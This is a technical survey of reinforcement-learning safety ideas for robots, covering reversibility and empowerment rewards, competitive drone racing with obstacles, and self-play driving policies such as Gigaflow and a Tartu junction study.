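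In the triangular arena, the wheels sometimes got stuck on the uneven floor. A stuck robot always ends up in the state where it started, so all its actions looked perfectly reversible. The reversibility learner predicted no collisions while the motors were stalling, and its accuracy fell sharply. Kruusmaa and colleagues blame the scoring method, which is fair because the learner was meant to judge reversibility and did so correctly. But a designer who relied on reversibility for safety would have no warning that the robot was stuck.

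### Penalising what can't be undone

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test for reinforcement learning. In one of its small grid worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down to a place from which it can't retrieve the box, while on a longer route it pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it's in a corner.

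Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. The shorter route had the higher return, as it did in the pillar example, where the scrape carried no penalty.

Leike and colleagues suggest penalising irreversible actions. In this grid, the penalty would have to outweigh the extra steps needed to avoid such actions. Training on the hidden score would also work, but the agent would learn only about boxes in this grid, and the researchers want it to learn a preference that carries over to other side effects.

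Outside a grid, the robot first has to learn which actions are irreversible. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate this from the order of events, without labelled examples of breakage. They train a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the agent's past came first. An intact vase always comes before the same vase in pieces, so the network can predict that order with confidence, but it can do no better than chance when a robot wanders between two spots and visits them in either order. The method treats a transition as irreversible if the network's confidence passes a chosen threshold.

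The estimate depends on how the robot behaved while collecting the data. If it always drove from the door to the window and never back, the drive would look as irreversible as breaking a vase.

Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two ways to use the estimate. One subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each irreversible action, which makes these actions rarer but still possible. The other removes them from the available choices. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier to detect when a robot practising on its own has reached a state it can't get out of and needs a person to intervene.

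*Learning to Undo* (2025) combined a reversibility estimate with a rollback operation that undoes bad moves. In two benchmark environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99 per cent and raised the total reward by roughly 55 to 66 per cent over ordinary Q-learning. The rollback was responsible for most of the improvement, and one form of reversibility estimate did harm when used without it. That makes the result hard to transfer to robots, which can't restore a broken cup the way a program can restore an earlier state of a simulation. The paper leaves real-world equivalents of rollback to future work.

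### Jobs that require irreversible actions

A robot that cuts, glues, pours or drills has to do things it can't undo. If the designer removes all irreversible actions, the robot can't do its job. A fixed penalty for irreversible actions lets the robot work if the reward is large enough, but the penalty is the same for cracking an egg into a bowl as for cracking the bowl. The designer could set a different penalty for each case, but would then be back to listing unwanted outcomes.

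Another option is to give the robot more ways to recover, as Kruusmaa and colleagues proposed with the robot that drives round behind the object. *Recova* (2026) does this for robot arms. An AI agent practises tasks and recoveries in a simulated copy of the scene, and the system then refines both on real robots. If no suitable recovery exists, a person demonstrates one and the system learns from it. Across four real workstations, fine-tuning raised the average success rate from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5. These figures, too, measure task completion, not damage.

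*LEAF* (2026), which studies AI agents that control robots, gives its agents the principle as a written instruction: "Probe before anything irreversible." Before releasing an object or pushing it towards an edge, for example, the agent should try a small, reversible test, such as lifting it partway or pushing it a short distance, and look at the result. This lets the robot act irreversibly once it has checked its assumptions. But the instruction lists which actions are hard to undo, whereas Kruusmaa and colleagues wanted the robot to discover them.

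### Empowerment

A related principle concerns how many options the robot has. *Empowerment* measures how much a robot can influence what it will later sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the maximum mutual information between the robot's actions and its later sensor state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

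$A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions that starts in state $s$, and $S'$ is what the robot senses afterwards. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is large if the robot can bring about many sensor states. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the actions are known, for example because the wheels slip at random. The maximum runs over all the ways the robot could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the robot could do rather than on what it does.

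In a world without randomness, the second entropy is zero and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the robot can reach. For example, a robot on a grid might be able to stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. In the open it can reach five cells in one step, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, but in a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.58 bits.

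| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| One empty cell from a wall | 5 | 2.32 bits | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A robot that moves to increase its empowerment will leave corners and walls, though no term measures contact or clearance. Unlike reversibility, this can create a margin. With one-step sequences, the robot has no reason to move further once there is an empty cell between it and the wall, but with two-step sequences it does. Sequence length therefore affects the margin much as the 80 mm range of Hao's potential field does, and someone has to choose both values.

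A longer sequence isn't always better. If it is long enough for the robot to reach every cell in the room from anywhere, all positions have the same empowerment, which then gives no basis for choosing between them. The number of possible sequences also grows from 3,125 with five steps to nearly 10 million with ten. In a 10-by-10 maze, Salge and colleagues report five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, equivalent to between 11 and 46 reachable cells.

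Movable objects have the opposite effect from walls. In a grid with a box that the robot can't push, empowerment falls near the box because it blocks the way. If the robot can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises near it because different routes leave the box in different places. The two principles therefore lead to different behaviour around a movable box, since Kruusmaa's robot learns not to push it and a robot seeking empowerment moves to where it can.

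In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) found both effects in more complex simulations. They trained one policy to seek states with high empowerment and another to carry out varied skills from those states. When empowerment covered everything about a four-legged "ant" and a ball in a closed arena, the ant walked to the middle and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and its skills kicked it in different directions. A simulated gripper moved in behind three blocks and its skills knocked them about, which would be unsafe near fragile objects such as glasses.

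The designers' choice of what to count therefore decides whether the robot avoids objects or disturbs them. In a survival game, Ji and colleagues counted only the items the agent carried. They left out the agent's health because it could gain empowerment by learning to control its health, including by lowering it. The agent still learned to dodge and kill enemies, because it would lose all influence if it died.

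### Leaving options open for people

A robot that maximises its own empowerment may harm people in doing so, for instance by pushing them out of its way. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) instead rewarded a simulated robot for the empowerment of the people near it. A robot that blocks a person's path reduces that person's empowerment, because they have less influence over where they go next.

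The reward for each step was

$$R = 0.75\,I + 0.25\,R_{\text{env}}$$

where $I$ is the estimated empowerment of the people. $R_{\text{env}}$ gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. It also gives a penalty of up to about 0.1 for coming within 0.2 of a person. The collision avoidance is therefore not emergent. The robot also began by learning from demonstrations by ORCA, a conventional collision-avoidance algorithm, and the simulated people used ORCA to avoid the robot.

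Van der Heiden and colleagues compared their robot with SARL, an existing reinforcement learning method without the empowerment reward, and with a robot that the simulated people couldn't see. Since nobody reacts to an invisible robot, its row shows how long people take when nothing disturbs them.

| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Distance from people | Robot's jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
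| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| With human empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Invisible | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.85 | 0.73 |

With the empowerment reward, people reached their destinations 15 per cent sooner than with SARL, as fast as if the robot hadn't affected them. The robot itself took 0.3 seconds longer. It also moved more smoothly, with lower jerk, though no term rewarded smoothness. In one example it waited for three people to pass, where SARL overtook two of them and made the third change course. Thirty volunteers, each steering one of the simulated people, rated the robots from 1 to 10 and gave the empowerment robot the highest scores.

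The collision rate was 0.1 per cent with empowerment and 0.2 per cent with SARL, a difference of less than one episode in the 500 tested. Both robots came uncomfortably close to people in 3 per cent of cases. The study is good evidence that human empowerment can make a simulated robot more considerate, but the explicit penalties and the demonstrations may account for all of its collision avoidance. Testing a robot trained without them would have helped show whether they do.

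Giving people more options doesn't always help either. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes that a robot maximising empowerment would offer people as many choices as possible, and proposes a different measure that avoids overwhelming them.

### Combining a principle with a task

Neither reversibility nor empowerment gives a robot anything useful to do. A robot can avoid irreversible actions by staying parked, and it can keep plenty of options open by sitting in the middle of an empty room. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a robot maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal where its empowerment is low. Many useful places have low empowerment, including charging docks in corners and shelves at the end of narrow aisles.

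Adding empowerment to a task reward can keep a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot on the grid earns 10 for docking in a corner, which ends the episode, plus a tenth of its one-step empowerment at every step. If it docks after 10 steps, it earns at most 12.3. If it stays on open floor for a 100-step episode, it earns 23.2 and never docks. The designer could reward only changes in empowerment, but this is a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged and so adds no safety margin.

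Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn of the same problem. They base the bonus on the highest empowerment reached anywhere along the robot's path, so that the robot doesn't lose reward by moving on. This helped agents learn to reach goals on five of nine simulated datasets and made little difference on the other four. But they use empowerment to guide exploration and reduce the bonus to zero halfway through training, so the finished policy is no longer rewarded for keeping the robot's options open.

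Estimating empowerment is also difficult. On a grid the robot can count cells, but an arm has infinitely many possible movements and positions. Garg and colleagues can't calculate the true value in such settings, so they check whether their estimates look sensible, for example high at maze junctions and low in dead ends. They adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere. Ji and colleagues found that some versions of their method gave high values to tiny, meaningless movements.

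Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, made empowerment manageable to calculate for simulated robot arms by looking only one action ahead. They also left the arm's own position out of the calculation, because otherwise the arm could gain reward just by moving. An untrained arm rarely touches anything, which leaves little data on how its actions affect objects, so they first rewarded it for novelty. Each of these changes moves the reward further from a universal principle. They expected empowerment to favour lifting a box over knocking it to the floor, because the result of a lift is easier for the arm to predict, but their experiments measured task performance, not breakages.

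The strongest recent result on physical robots addresses a narrower question, whether the robot can still recover from its current state. In *RAYA*, Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the smallest safety margin a drone will have over the next stretch of flight. The drone's controller, which plans by optimisation instead of using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, tries to keep that margin above a threshold. As the margin shrinks, a second learned component puts less weight on following the planned path and more on keeping the drone level, so that it can still recover.

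In 4,200 simulated flights with strong disturbances, the ordinary controller kept the drone flying in 34.2 per cent. Correcting its commands afterwards with the predicted margin gave 34.5 per cent, using the margin during planning gave 37.5 per cent, and also relaxing the task gave 40.8 per cent. Mahajan and colleagues then flew a 35-gram Crazyflie drone in wind, with either altered aerodynamics or an unexpected 40 per cent loss of motor command. Their controller completed all 10 of its missions, while three other controllers failed every time. But their definition of failure was specific to the drone. In the simulated flights it meant hitting the floor, tilting too far or rotating too fast, and the designers set those limits by hand.

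## Does racing an opponent teach a drone to avoid obstacles?

Racing gives a robot a task, unlike reversibility and empowerment. A drone that crashes usually loses, so a designer might hope that rewarding it for winning will also teach it to fly carefully.

In drone racing, small four-rotor drones fly through gates in a fixed order. In December 2025, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio published *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, which compares two ways of training them. One rewards a drone for getting closer to the next gate, and the other rewards it for beating an opponent. The researchers tested both methods on tracks with and without obstacles.

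### Two rewards, with and without an opponent

The obvious score for a racing drone is its lap time, but an untrained drone never completes a lap and so never gets a score. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded progress along the straight line between gates. Later work often uses a simpler version,

$$r_{\text{prog}} = \lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)$$

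where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate at step $t$. Designers add other terms to it. Pasumarti (2025), in *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, a course project that preceded the December paper, used

$$r = 0.5\,(d_{t-1}-d_t) + r_{\text{pass}} - 0.0005\,\lVert a_t\rVert - 0.0002\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2 - 5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

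Here $a_t$ is the action, and $r_{\text{pass}}$ is $1-d_t$ when the drone passes a gate. The dense reward in the December paper is also based on progress towards the gate.

The terms of the sparse reward that concern racing and collisions are

$$r = r_{\text{gate}} + r_{\text{lap}} - 2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}] - 0.1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{contact}]$$

The drone gets a bonus of $r_{\text{gate}}$ for passing a gate and $r_{\text{lap}}$ for completing a lap. When it has an opponent, the two drones compete for these bonuses. A crash puts the drone out of the race, while a contact is a collision it survives.

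Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio trained four kinds of policy: dense solo, sparse solo, dense racing (rewarded for progress and for competing) and sparse racing. In the racing versions, two drones learned at the same time by racing each other.

They describe the progress reward as one that prescribes behaviour. Two years earlier, Song, Romero and colleagues had called much the same reward a task-level objective in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), because they were comparing it with a reward for following a precomputed trajectory. Song's team trained a drone on each reward with the same learning algorithm. When they switched to a more realistic simulator, the drone trained on gate progress still passed every gate, while the one trained to follow the trajectory failed. The progress reward therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, because it leaves the path open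 but scores every movement by whether it brings the drone closer to the gate.

One track was a figure of eight and the other had a more complex layout. Their lengths, estimated from lap times and speeds, were roughly 19 and 28 metres. The policies had the drone's position on the track but not the positions of the obstacles, so they had to learn during training which places to avoid. This works only while the obstacles stay put, because the policies could not detect that an obstacle had been moved before a race. At best, these drones learned a route round particular obstacles.

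### Flying alone

Each solo policy flew 50 runs of three laps on every track, from varied starting positions.

| Reward | Track | Average lap | Collisions in 50 runs | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 0 | 100% |
| Dense | Figure of eight, obstacles | – | 175 | 0% |
| Dense | Complex | 5.68 s | 1 | 98% |
| Dense | Complex, obstacles | – | 0 | 0% |
| Sparse | Figure of eight | 5.29 s | 0 | 100% |
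| Sparse | Figure of eight, obstacles | 5.72 s | 12 | 98% |
| Sparse | Complex | 6.42 s | 16 | 94% |
| Sparse | Complex, obstacles | 10.08 s | 69 | 0% |

The dense reward produced lap times 10 to 12 per cent shorter on clear tracks, but it produced no completed laps on tracks with obstacles.

It failed differently on the two obstacle tracks, though. On the figure of eight, the drone collided 3.5 times per run. On the complex track, it never hit anything but never completed the course either, so a safety test that counted only collisions would give that policy a perfect score there.

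The sparse solo policy learned the detour on the figure-of-eight track. Multiplying lap time by speed suggests that it flew about 4 metres further per lap than it did with no obstacles. On the complex track with obstacles, it finished a few laps but no full run. Those laps were about 46 metres long, so the drone strayed far from the 28-metre route.

### Does a progress reward rule out detours?

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio blame the progress reward because it discourages the drone from moving away from the gate. It does penalise each step away, but over a whole flight from one gate to the next, the progress terms cancel like Ng's potentials and add up to $\lambda\,(d_0-d_T)$, whatever the route. A drone that backs away from an obstacle regains the lost reward as it approaches the gate, so without discounting, a detour doesn't reduce its total progress reward.

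Discounting does reduce the return from a detour, because the loss comes first and the gain later. Suppose a drone is stuck in front of an obstacle, 2 metres short of the gate. It flies at 4 m/s, or 0.08 metres per step at 50 steps a second, and $\lambda$ is 1. To get round, it has to retreat until it is 2.4 metres from the gate and then fly in. Without discounting, the drone earns −0.4 + 2.4 = 2 for this detour. With the discount factor of 0.99 from Pasumarti's course project, it earns about 1.59, which is still more than the zero it earns by staying put.

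So the detour is still much better than staying put, even without counting any bonus for the gate or progress towards later ones. At this discount factor, the drone would have to retreat about 3 metres before staying put became better. At 0.999, the value used in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), which trains racing drones with a similar progress reward, it would have to retreat nearly 12 metres. The sparse solo policy's detours on the figure of eight added only about 4 metres to a whole lap, so discounting is unlikely to have stopped the dense policy there, unless the discount factor was much lower than these.

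That leaves exploration, which a drone does by trying small random variations on its current behaviour. In the example, the first five steps of the detour lose 0.4, and the drone needs another five to recover it. A variation that lasts fewer than ten steps therefore produces a net loss, and one that clips the obstacle loses more. The drone settles into a local optimum in front of the obstacle, much as Pham and colleagues' arm settled at its starting pose.

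A 2026 experiment supports this reading. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, trained a drone with the same kind of progress term and a discount factor of 0.99. Their drone had a depth camera, and the obstacles changed position. They trained it in three stages:

1. slow flight on an empty track;
2. slow flight among obstacles;
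3. fast flight among denser obstacles.

After staged training, the drone completed all ten simulated trials on each of three tracks. When trained on the full task from the start, it completed none. The success of staged training shows that the progress term does not rule out detours.

Sun and colleagues did specify obstacle avoidance in the reward. It subtracts 4 for a crash and, at every step, an amount that grows as the nearest obstacle gets closer. Without the distance penalty, the success rate fell to between 30 and 40 per cent, even with staged training and the crash penalty. As with Hao's arm, penalising contact was less effective than penalising closeness.

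Another solution is to change what counts as progress. In *Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Penicka, Song and colleagues (2022) first planned a path round the obstacles and then rewarded progress along it, so flying the detour earned reward immediately. They still had to train a slow policy before a fast one to avoid poor local optima. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio object that planning a path in advance would fail if the obstacles moved. The objection is fair, but their own drones couldn't detect a moved obstacle either.

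The sparse reward avoids this problem because the drone loses no reward by backing away from a gate. But the drone has to reach gates by chance before it can learn anything, which may be why the solo policy trained with the sparse reward coped with the easier obstacle track but not the harder one.

### What the opponent added

The four kinds of policy then raced one another in simulation, with 50 races per pairing on each track. The first drone to complete three laps won, and if both crashed, the race was a draw. The sparse racing policy won 91.17 per cent of its races on average, equivalent to 547 wins in 600.

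That average somewhat overstates the sparse racing policy's ability, because in five of its twelve pairings the opponent belonged to a type that couldn't get round the track because of the obstacles, so the policy only had to finish. Its results without obstacles are more informative. It beat the dense solo policy in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track, although the dense reward was designed for these conditions. On the figure of eight, it won only 62 per cent of races against the sparse solo policy and 66 per cent against the dense racing policy. It often lost these races because the other drone flew into it or behaved erratically.

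The best evidence that competition helped with obstacles comes from the hardest track, where the sparse solo policy completed no runs. The sparse racing policy must have won at least 82 per cent of its races against every opponent there for the overall average to reach 91.17 per cent, and each win required three complete laps. The two policies differ in whether they trained against an opponent, which seems to explain the gap in their results.

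It's less clear how racing teaches a drone to avoid obstacles. An opponent of similar ability makes the task harder as the drone improves, a bit like Sun and colleagues' stages, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other explanations. Pasumarti's course project suggests that the opponent has to be beatable. Its drone trained against a fixed policy that could already race, and a sparse bonus for reaching gates before the opponent produced no overtaking. The learner was nearly always behind, so it had little experience of being in front. However, its policy also had no memory of earlier steps, which may explain the failure, since the other memoryless policies didn't overtake even with a dense competition reward.

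With a dense reward, the policy trained against an opponent still failed on the obstacle tracks and often did worse than the policy trained alone. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio suspect that two dense reward terms are hard to balance.

### The penalties in the sparse reward

Obstacle avoidance in this experiment is not emergent under the strict definition, because the sparse reward penalises both crashes and contacts. A crash also prevents the drone from earning any later bonuses. It is more reasonable to call the agile flying emergent, since the bonuses don't specify a speed or a racing line.

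The penalties clearly weren't enough to teach avoidance, because the sparse solo policy collided 69 times in 50 runs on the hardest track. None of the four setups removes the penalties, so whether they were necessary is an open question. A drone that hits an obstacle loses time and perhaps the race, so it would probably still learn some avoidance without them. But time pressure alone taught Eftekhar and colleagues' indoor robot only weak avoidance.

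An opponent can also make a drone fly less safely. On the complex track, the sparse racing policy reached a top speed of 9.9 m/s against a competitive rival and took the last gate at 8.3 m/s. Once the rival had crashed, the top speed fell to 8.7 m/s and the speed at the last gate to 5.4 m/s. The crash penalty was the same in both cases, but with no rival left to compete for the bonuses, the drone could collect them at a safer speed.

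### The blocking move

In one race between physical drones, the leader was only slightly ahead as the two approached a gate. It took a wide line into the gate, which forced the drone behind it to the outside and into the gate's frame. When the opponent had crashed, the policy flew a visibly safer line through the same part of the track.

The reward has no term for blocking, so the leader's blocking is emergent behaviour in the strict sense. The leader's reward also does nothing to discourage the resulting collision, because the penalty applies to the drone that hits the frame. The leader keeps its position and can collect the remaining bonuses unopposed. A policy trained this way learns to protect its own drone, and may learn that another drone's crash is useful.

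Written racing rules don't necessarily fix this. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) race drones that plan their moves by optimisation. The drone behind must stay at least 0.35 metres from the one in front or it loses the race, so their planner penalises collisions only for the drone behind. These rules give the follower a stronger reason to keep clear, but the leader still isn't penalised for pushing it into a gate. To discourage the block, a designer would have to add another term by hand that penalises the leader for its rival's crash.

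### Three races per pairing

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio also flew the policies on physical drones without further training. In the simulated conditions used for this comparison, the dense solo and sparse racing policies both flew without collisions. On the physical figure of eight, the dense solo policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.76 m/s, and the sparse racing policy's by 0.43 m/s. The sparse racing policy also crashed less often per attempted lap, and it was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles.

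These results are encouraging, but they come from very few flights. Each pairing raced three times, and if two drones were evenly matched, one of them would still win all three races a quarter of the time. On the complex track, the sparse racing policy beat the dense solo policy twice, and the third race was a draw after a collision. The researchers suggest that an opponent exposes the policy to more varied situations in training, which prepares it for the differences between simulator and reality, but they did not test this.

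Across all the races on the physical figure of eight, the two policies had the same average win rate, even though the sparse racing policy did better when they raced each other. The averages were equal because the sparse racing policy crashed in all three races against the dense racing policy, and each ended in a draw. The dense racing policy transferred badly to the physical drones and lost to its other opponents, but it flew differently from the opponent the sparse racing policy had trained against, and was more dangerous to the sparse racing policy than a fast opponent was. The sparse racing policy crashed twice with a clear lead and once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate.

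### Up to four drones in the air

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) address that problem in the closest follow-up, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They raced up to four physical drones at up to 22 m/s. Their obstacles were gates, walls and other drones, whose positions and velocities each policy received from a motion-capture system.

In the first attempt, four drones trained together, each with its own policy. They hardly ever collided, because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When each policy raced copies of itself instead, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average, because the policies had learned to avoid particular partners.

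Geles and colleagues addressed this by training against varied opponents, a method they call league play. A single learner races earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time. Otherwise it races opponents from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including some that trained alone and ignore other drones. Averaged over races with one to eight copies of the same policy, league play cut the crash rate to 23.30 per cent, from 77.99 per cent for policies trained alone. Performance still fell as more drones raced together, and with eight drones they completed an average of 56 per cent of the race.

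On the physical track, the drones completed an average of 90.87 per cent of the course in three four-drone races. In five one-against-one races with a five-time Swiss champion, the policy completed every race, while the champion completed an average of 53.33 per cent of the course, though he had never crashed when flying alone.

Geles and colleagues write that the policies learned this behaviour without explicit safety constraints. That's accurate if a constraint means a limit stated separately from the reward. The reward itself contains a good deal about safety:

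$$r = (d_{t-1}-d_t) - 0.005\,\lVert\omega\rVert - r_{\text{prox}} + 0.01\,\frac{N-(\text{rank}-1)}{N}$$

Here $\omega$ is the drone's rotation rate and $N$ is the number of drones. The penalty $r_{\text{prox}}$ applies within 20 cm of another drone and rises steeply as the gap closes. Every collision carries a further penalty. Collisions also end the episode, except for a random tenth of those between drones.

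The caution probably comes from the future reward a drone loses when its episode ends. At 15 m/s, a typical racing speed here, a drone receives 0.3 per step for progress. With the discount factor of 0.985, the progress reward still to come totals about 20, while the penalty for hitting another drone is about 1.15. The reward for racing position is tiny, with the leader of four drones receiving only 0.0075 more per step than the one in last place.

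This is mainly a progress reward with safety terms, used in a simulator with many other drones. Its success shows that dense rewards can work with several drones, although the dense racing policy in the 2025 experiment might have suggested otherwise. The setup doesn't test whether rewarding drones for winning makes them fly carefully, because winning contributes little to the reward.

In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the policies trained alone had the highest rate of unfinished races but also took the largest share of first places. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that those wins may outweigh the crashes when only first place matters.

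## Which traffic rules emerge when simulated cars train together?

Two cars that meet at a junction usually have different destinations, and a collision stops both of them. Unlike a racing drone, which can gain from a rival's crash, each car therefore benefits from letting the other pass. Simulated cars that train among copies of themselves might learn to merge and take turns without anyone writing those rules into the reward.

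### Gigaflow

The largest test of this idea comes from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics cards. They estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the run at under $8,000.

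Gigaflow gives each car the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the car's next waypoints, without simulating cameras. Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and one neural network controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

Gigaflow draws random reward weights for each road user at the start of an episode, because cars with the same reward would all drive in much the same way. The policy takes these weights as an input and learns a driving style to suit each set. It receives a car's own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to cope with both careful and reckless drivers. After training, a designer can choose a style by setting the weights.

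| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Colliding with a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Accelerating or jerking too hard | −(0 to 0.1) per step for each limit exceeded |

Smaller terms reward the car for staying centred in its lane and moving forward, and penalise it for driving against traffic, reversing and taking time.

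Under the strict definition, Gigaflow's cars did not learn on their own to avoid collisions, stop at red lights or drive on the correct side of the road. Stop signs are less certain, because the paper's main text lists running them among the penalised violations, but its appendix describes a penalty only for crossing a stop line on red.

The setup also encourages careful driving by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training, so that cars don't learn to run them to avoid a long wait. Discounting makes rewards worth less the later they arrive. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait cuts the value of later rewards by about 3 per cent, and a two-minute wait cuts it by about 33 per cent. A car with four goals left would lose at most 0.13 in reward by waiting ten seconds, but could lose up to 1.3 by waiting two minutes, which is more than the largest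 penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained policy also waits at much longer lights.

The simulation also includes bad drivers. Up to 5 per cent of the cars sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The policy trains on the experience of the cars around the bad drivers, but not on the bad drivers' own, so it learns to leave room for mistakes.

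The cars learned to merge, yield and negotiate a way through a jam, although no reward term measures any of these. In one test, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. Some began to merge across several lanes after 5 billion steps, and all did so reliably after 100 billion. Learning to avoid collisions, which the reward penalises directly, took about a hundredth of the experience needed to learn to merge reliably.

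Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of them. On three sets of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with scripted hazards, it scored 92 to 99 out of 100, while the best earlier drivers scored 83 to 94. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded city traffic, it scored 93.8 against an earlier best of 92.2. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for the best earlier learned driver. The team examined all 187 of the policy's Waymax collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five, all of which were its fault.

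In a separate test, the cars drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but this comparison makes the policy look safer than it is. Every car in the test ran the same policy with its weights set for caution, and the team removed the random disturbances used in training. They also made each vehicle look 10 cm larger on every side, which gave the cars a safety margin they hadn't learned.

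A real car would need to drive from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a Gigaflow-style policy, then trained a camera-based policy to copy it using simple rendered scenes. After adapting its vision component to real images, they tested the camera-based policy in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. The policy scored 38.5, slightly higher than the same network trained on human driving, which scored 35.7. It did much better on routes of medium difficulty and worse on the easiest and hardest ones. Neither team put its policy in a physical car.

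### Why the cars can yield without learning who has priority

Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction at the same moment. Each car loses 1 point of reward if they crash and 0.05 if it waits briefly. If both wait, they have to start again, which lowers each car's reward by 0.1.

| Main-road car | Side-road car | Main-road car's return | Side-road car's return |
|---|---|---|---|
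| Goes | Goes | −1 | −1 |
| Goes | Waits | 0 | −0.05 |
| Waits | Goes | −0.05 | 0 |
| Waits | Waits | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each car does best by waiting when the other goes and going when the other waits. This makes two arrangements stable, both with the same combined return. Traffic law requires the one in which the side-road car waits, but nothing in the rewards favours it over the other.

The cars still need a way to decide who goes first. Because they run the same policy, they can use any cue that both can observe, such as which car is closer to the junction or moving faster. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that self-play can settle on conventions that work well among the trained cars but clash with those of human drivers.

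### Sixty-three conflicts in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) tests whether simulated cars had learned the legal convention. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained policies much like Gigaflow's on a detailed map of their city, where they hope to run one on a real car. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a similar reward with random weights, which penalises collisions, leaving the road and crossing a stop line on red. Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so they treated every line at these signs as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing it.

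In 63 staged conflicts, a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions. The car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of cases (about 37), and the car behind the line yielded in 41 per cent (about 26). That split could easily arise by chance if priority had no effect on which car yielded.

Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the same conflicts. The outcome changed in one case, where the car behind the hidden line started to yield as the law requires. The cars had learned to take turns, but there is no sign that they used the line to decide which car went first.

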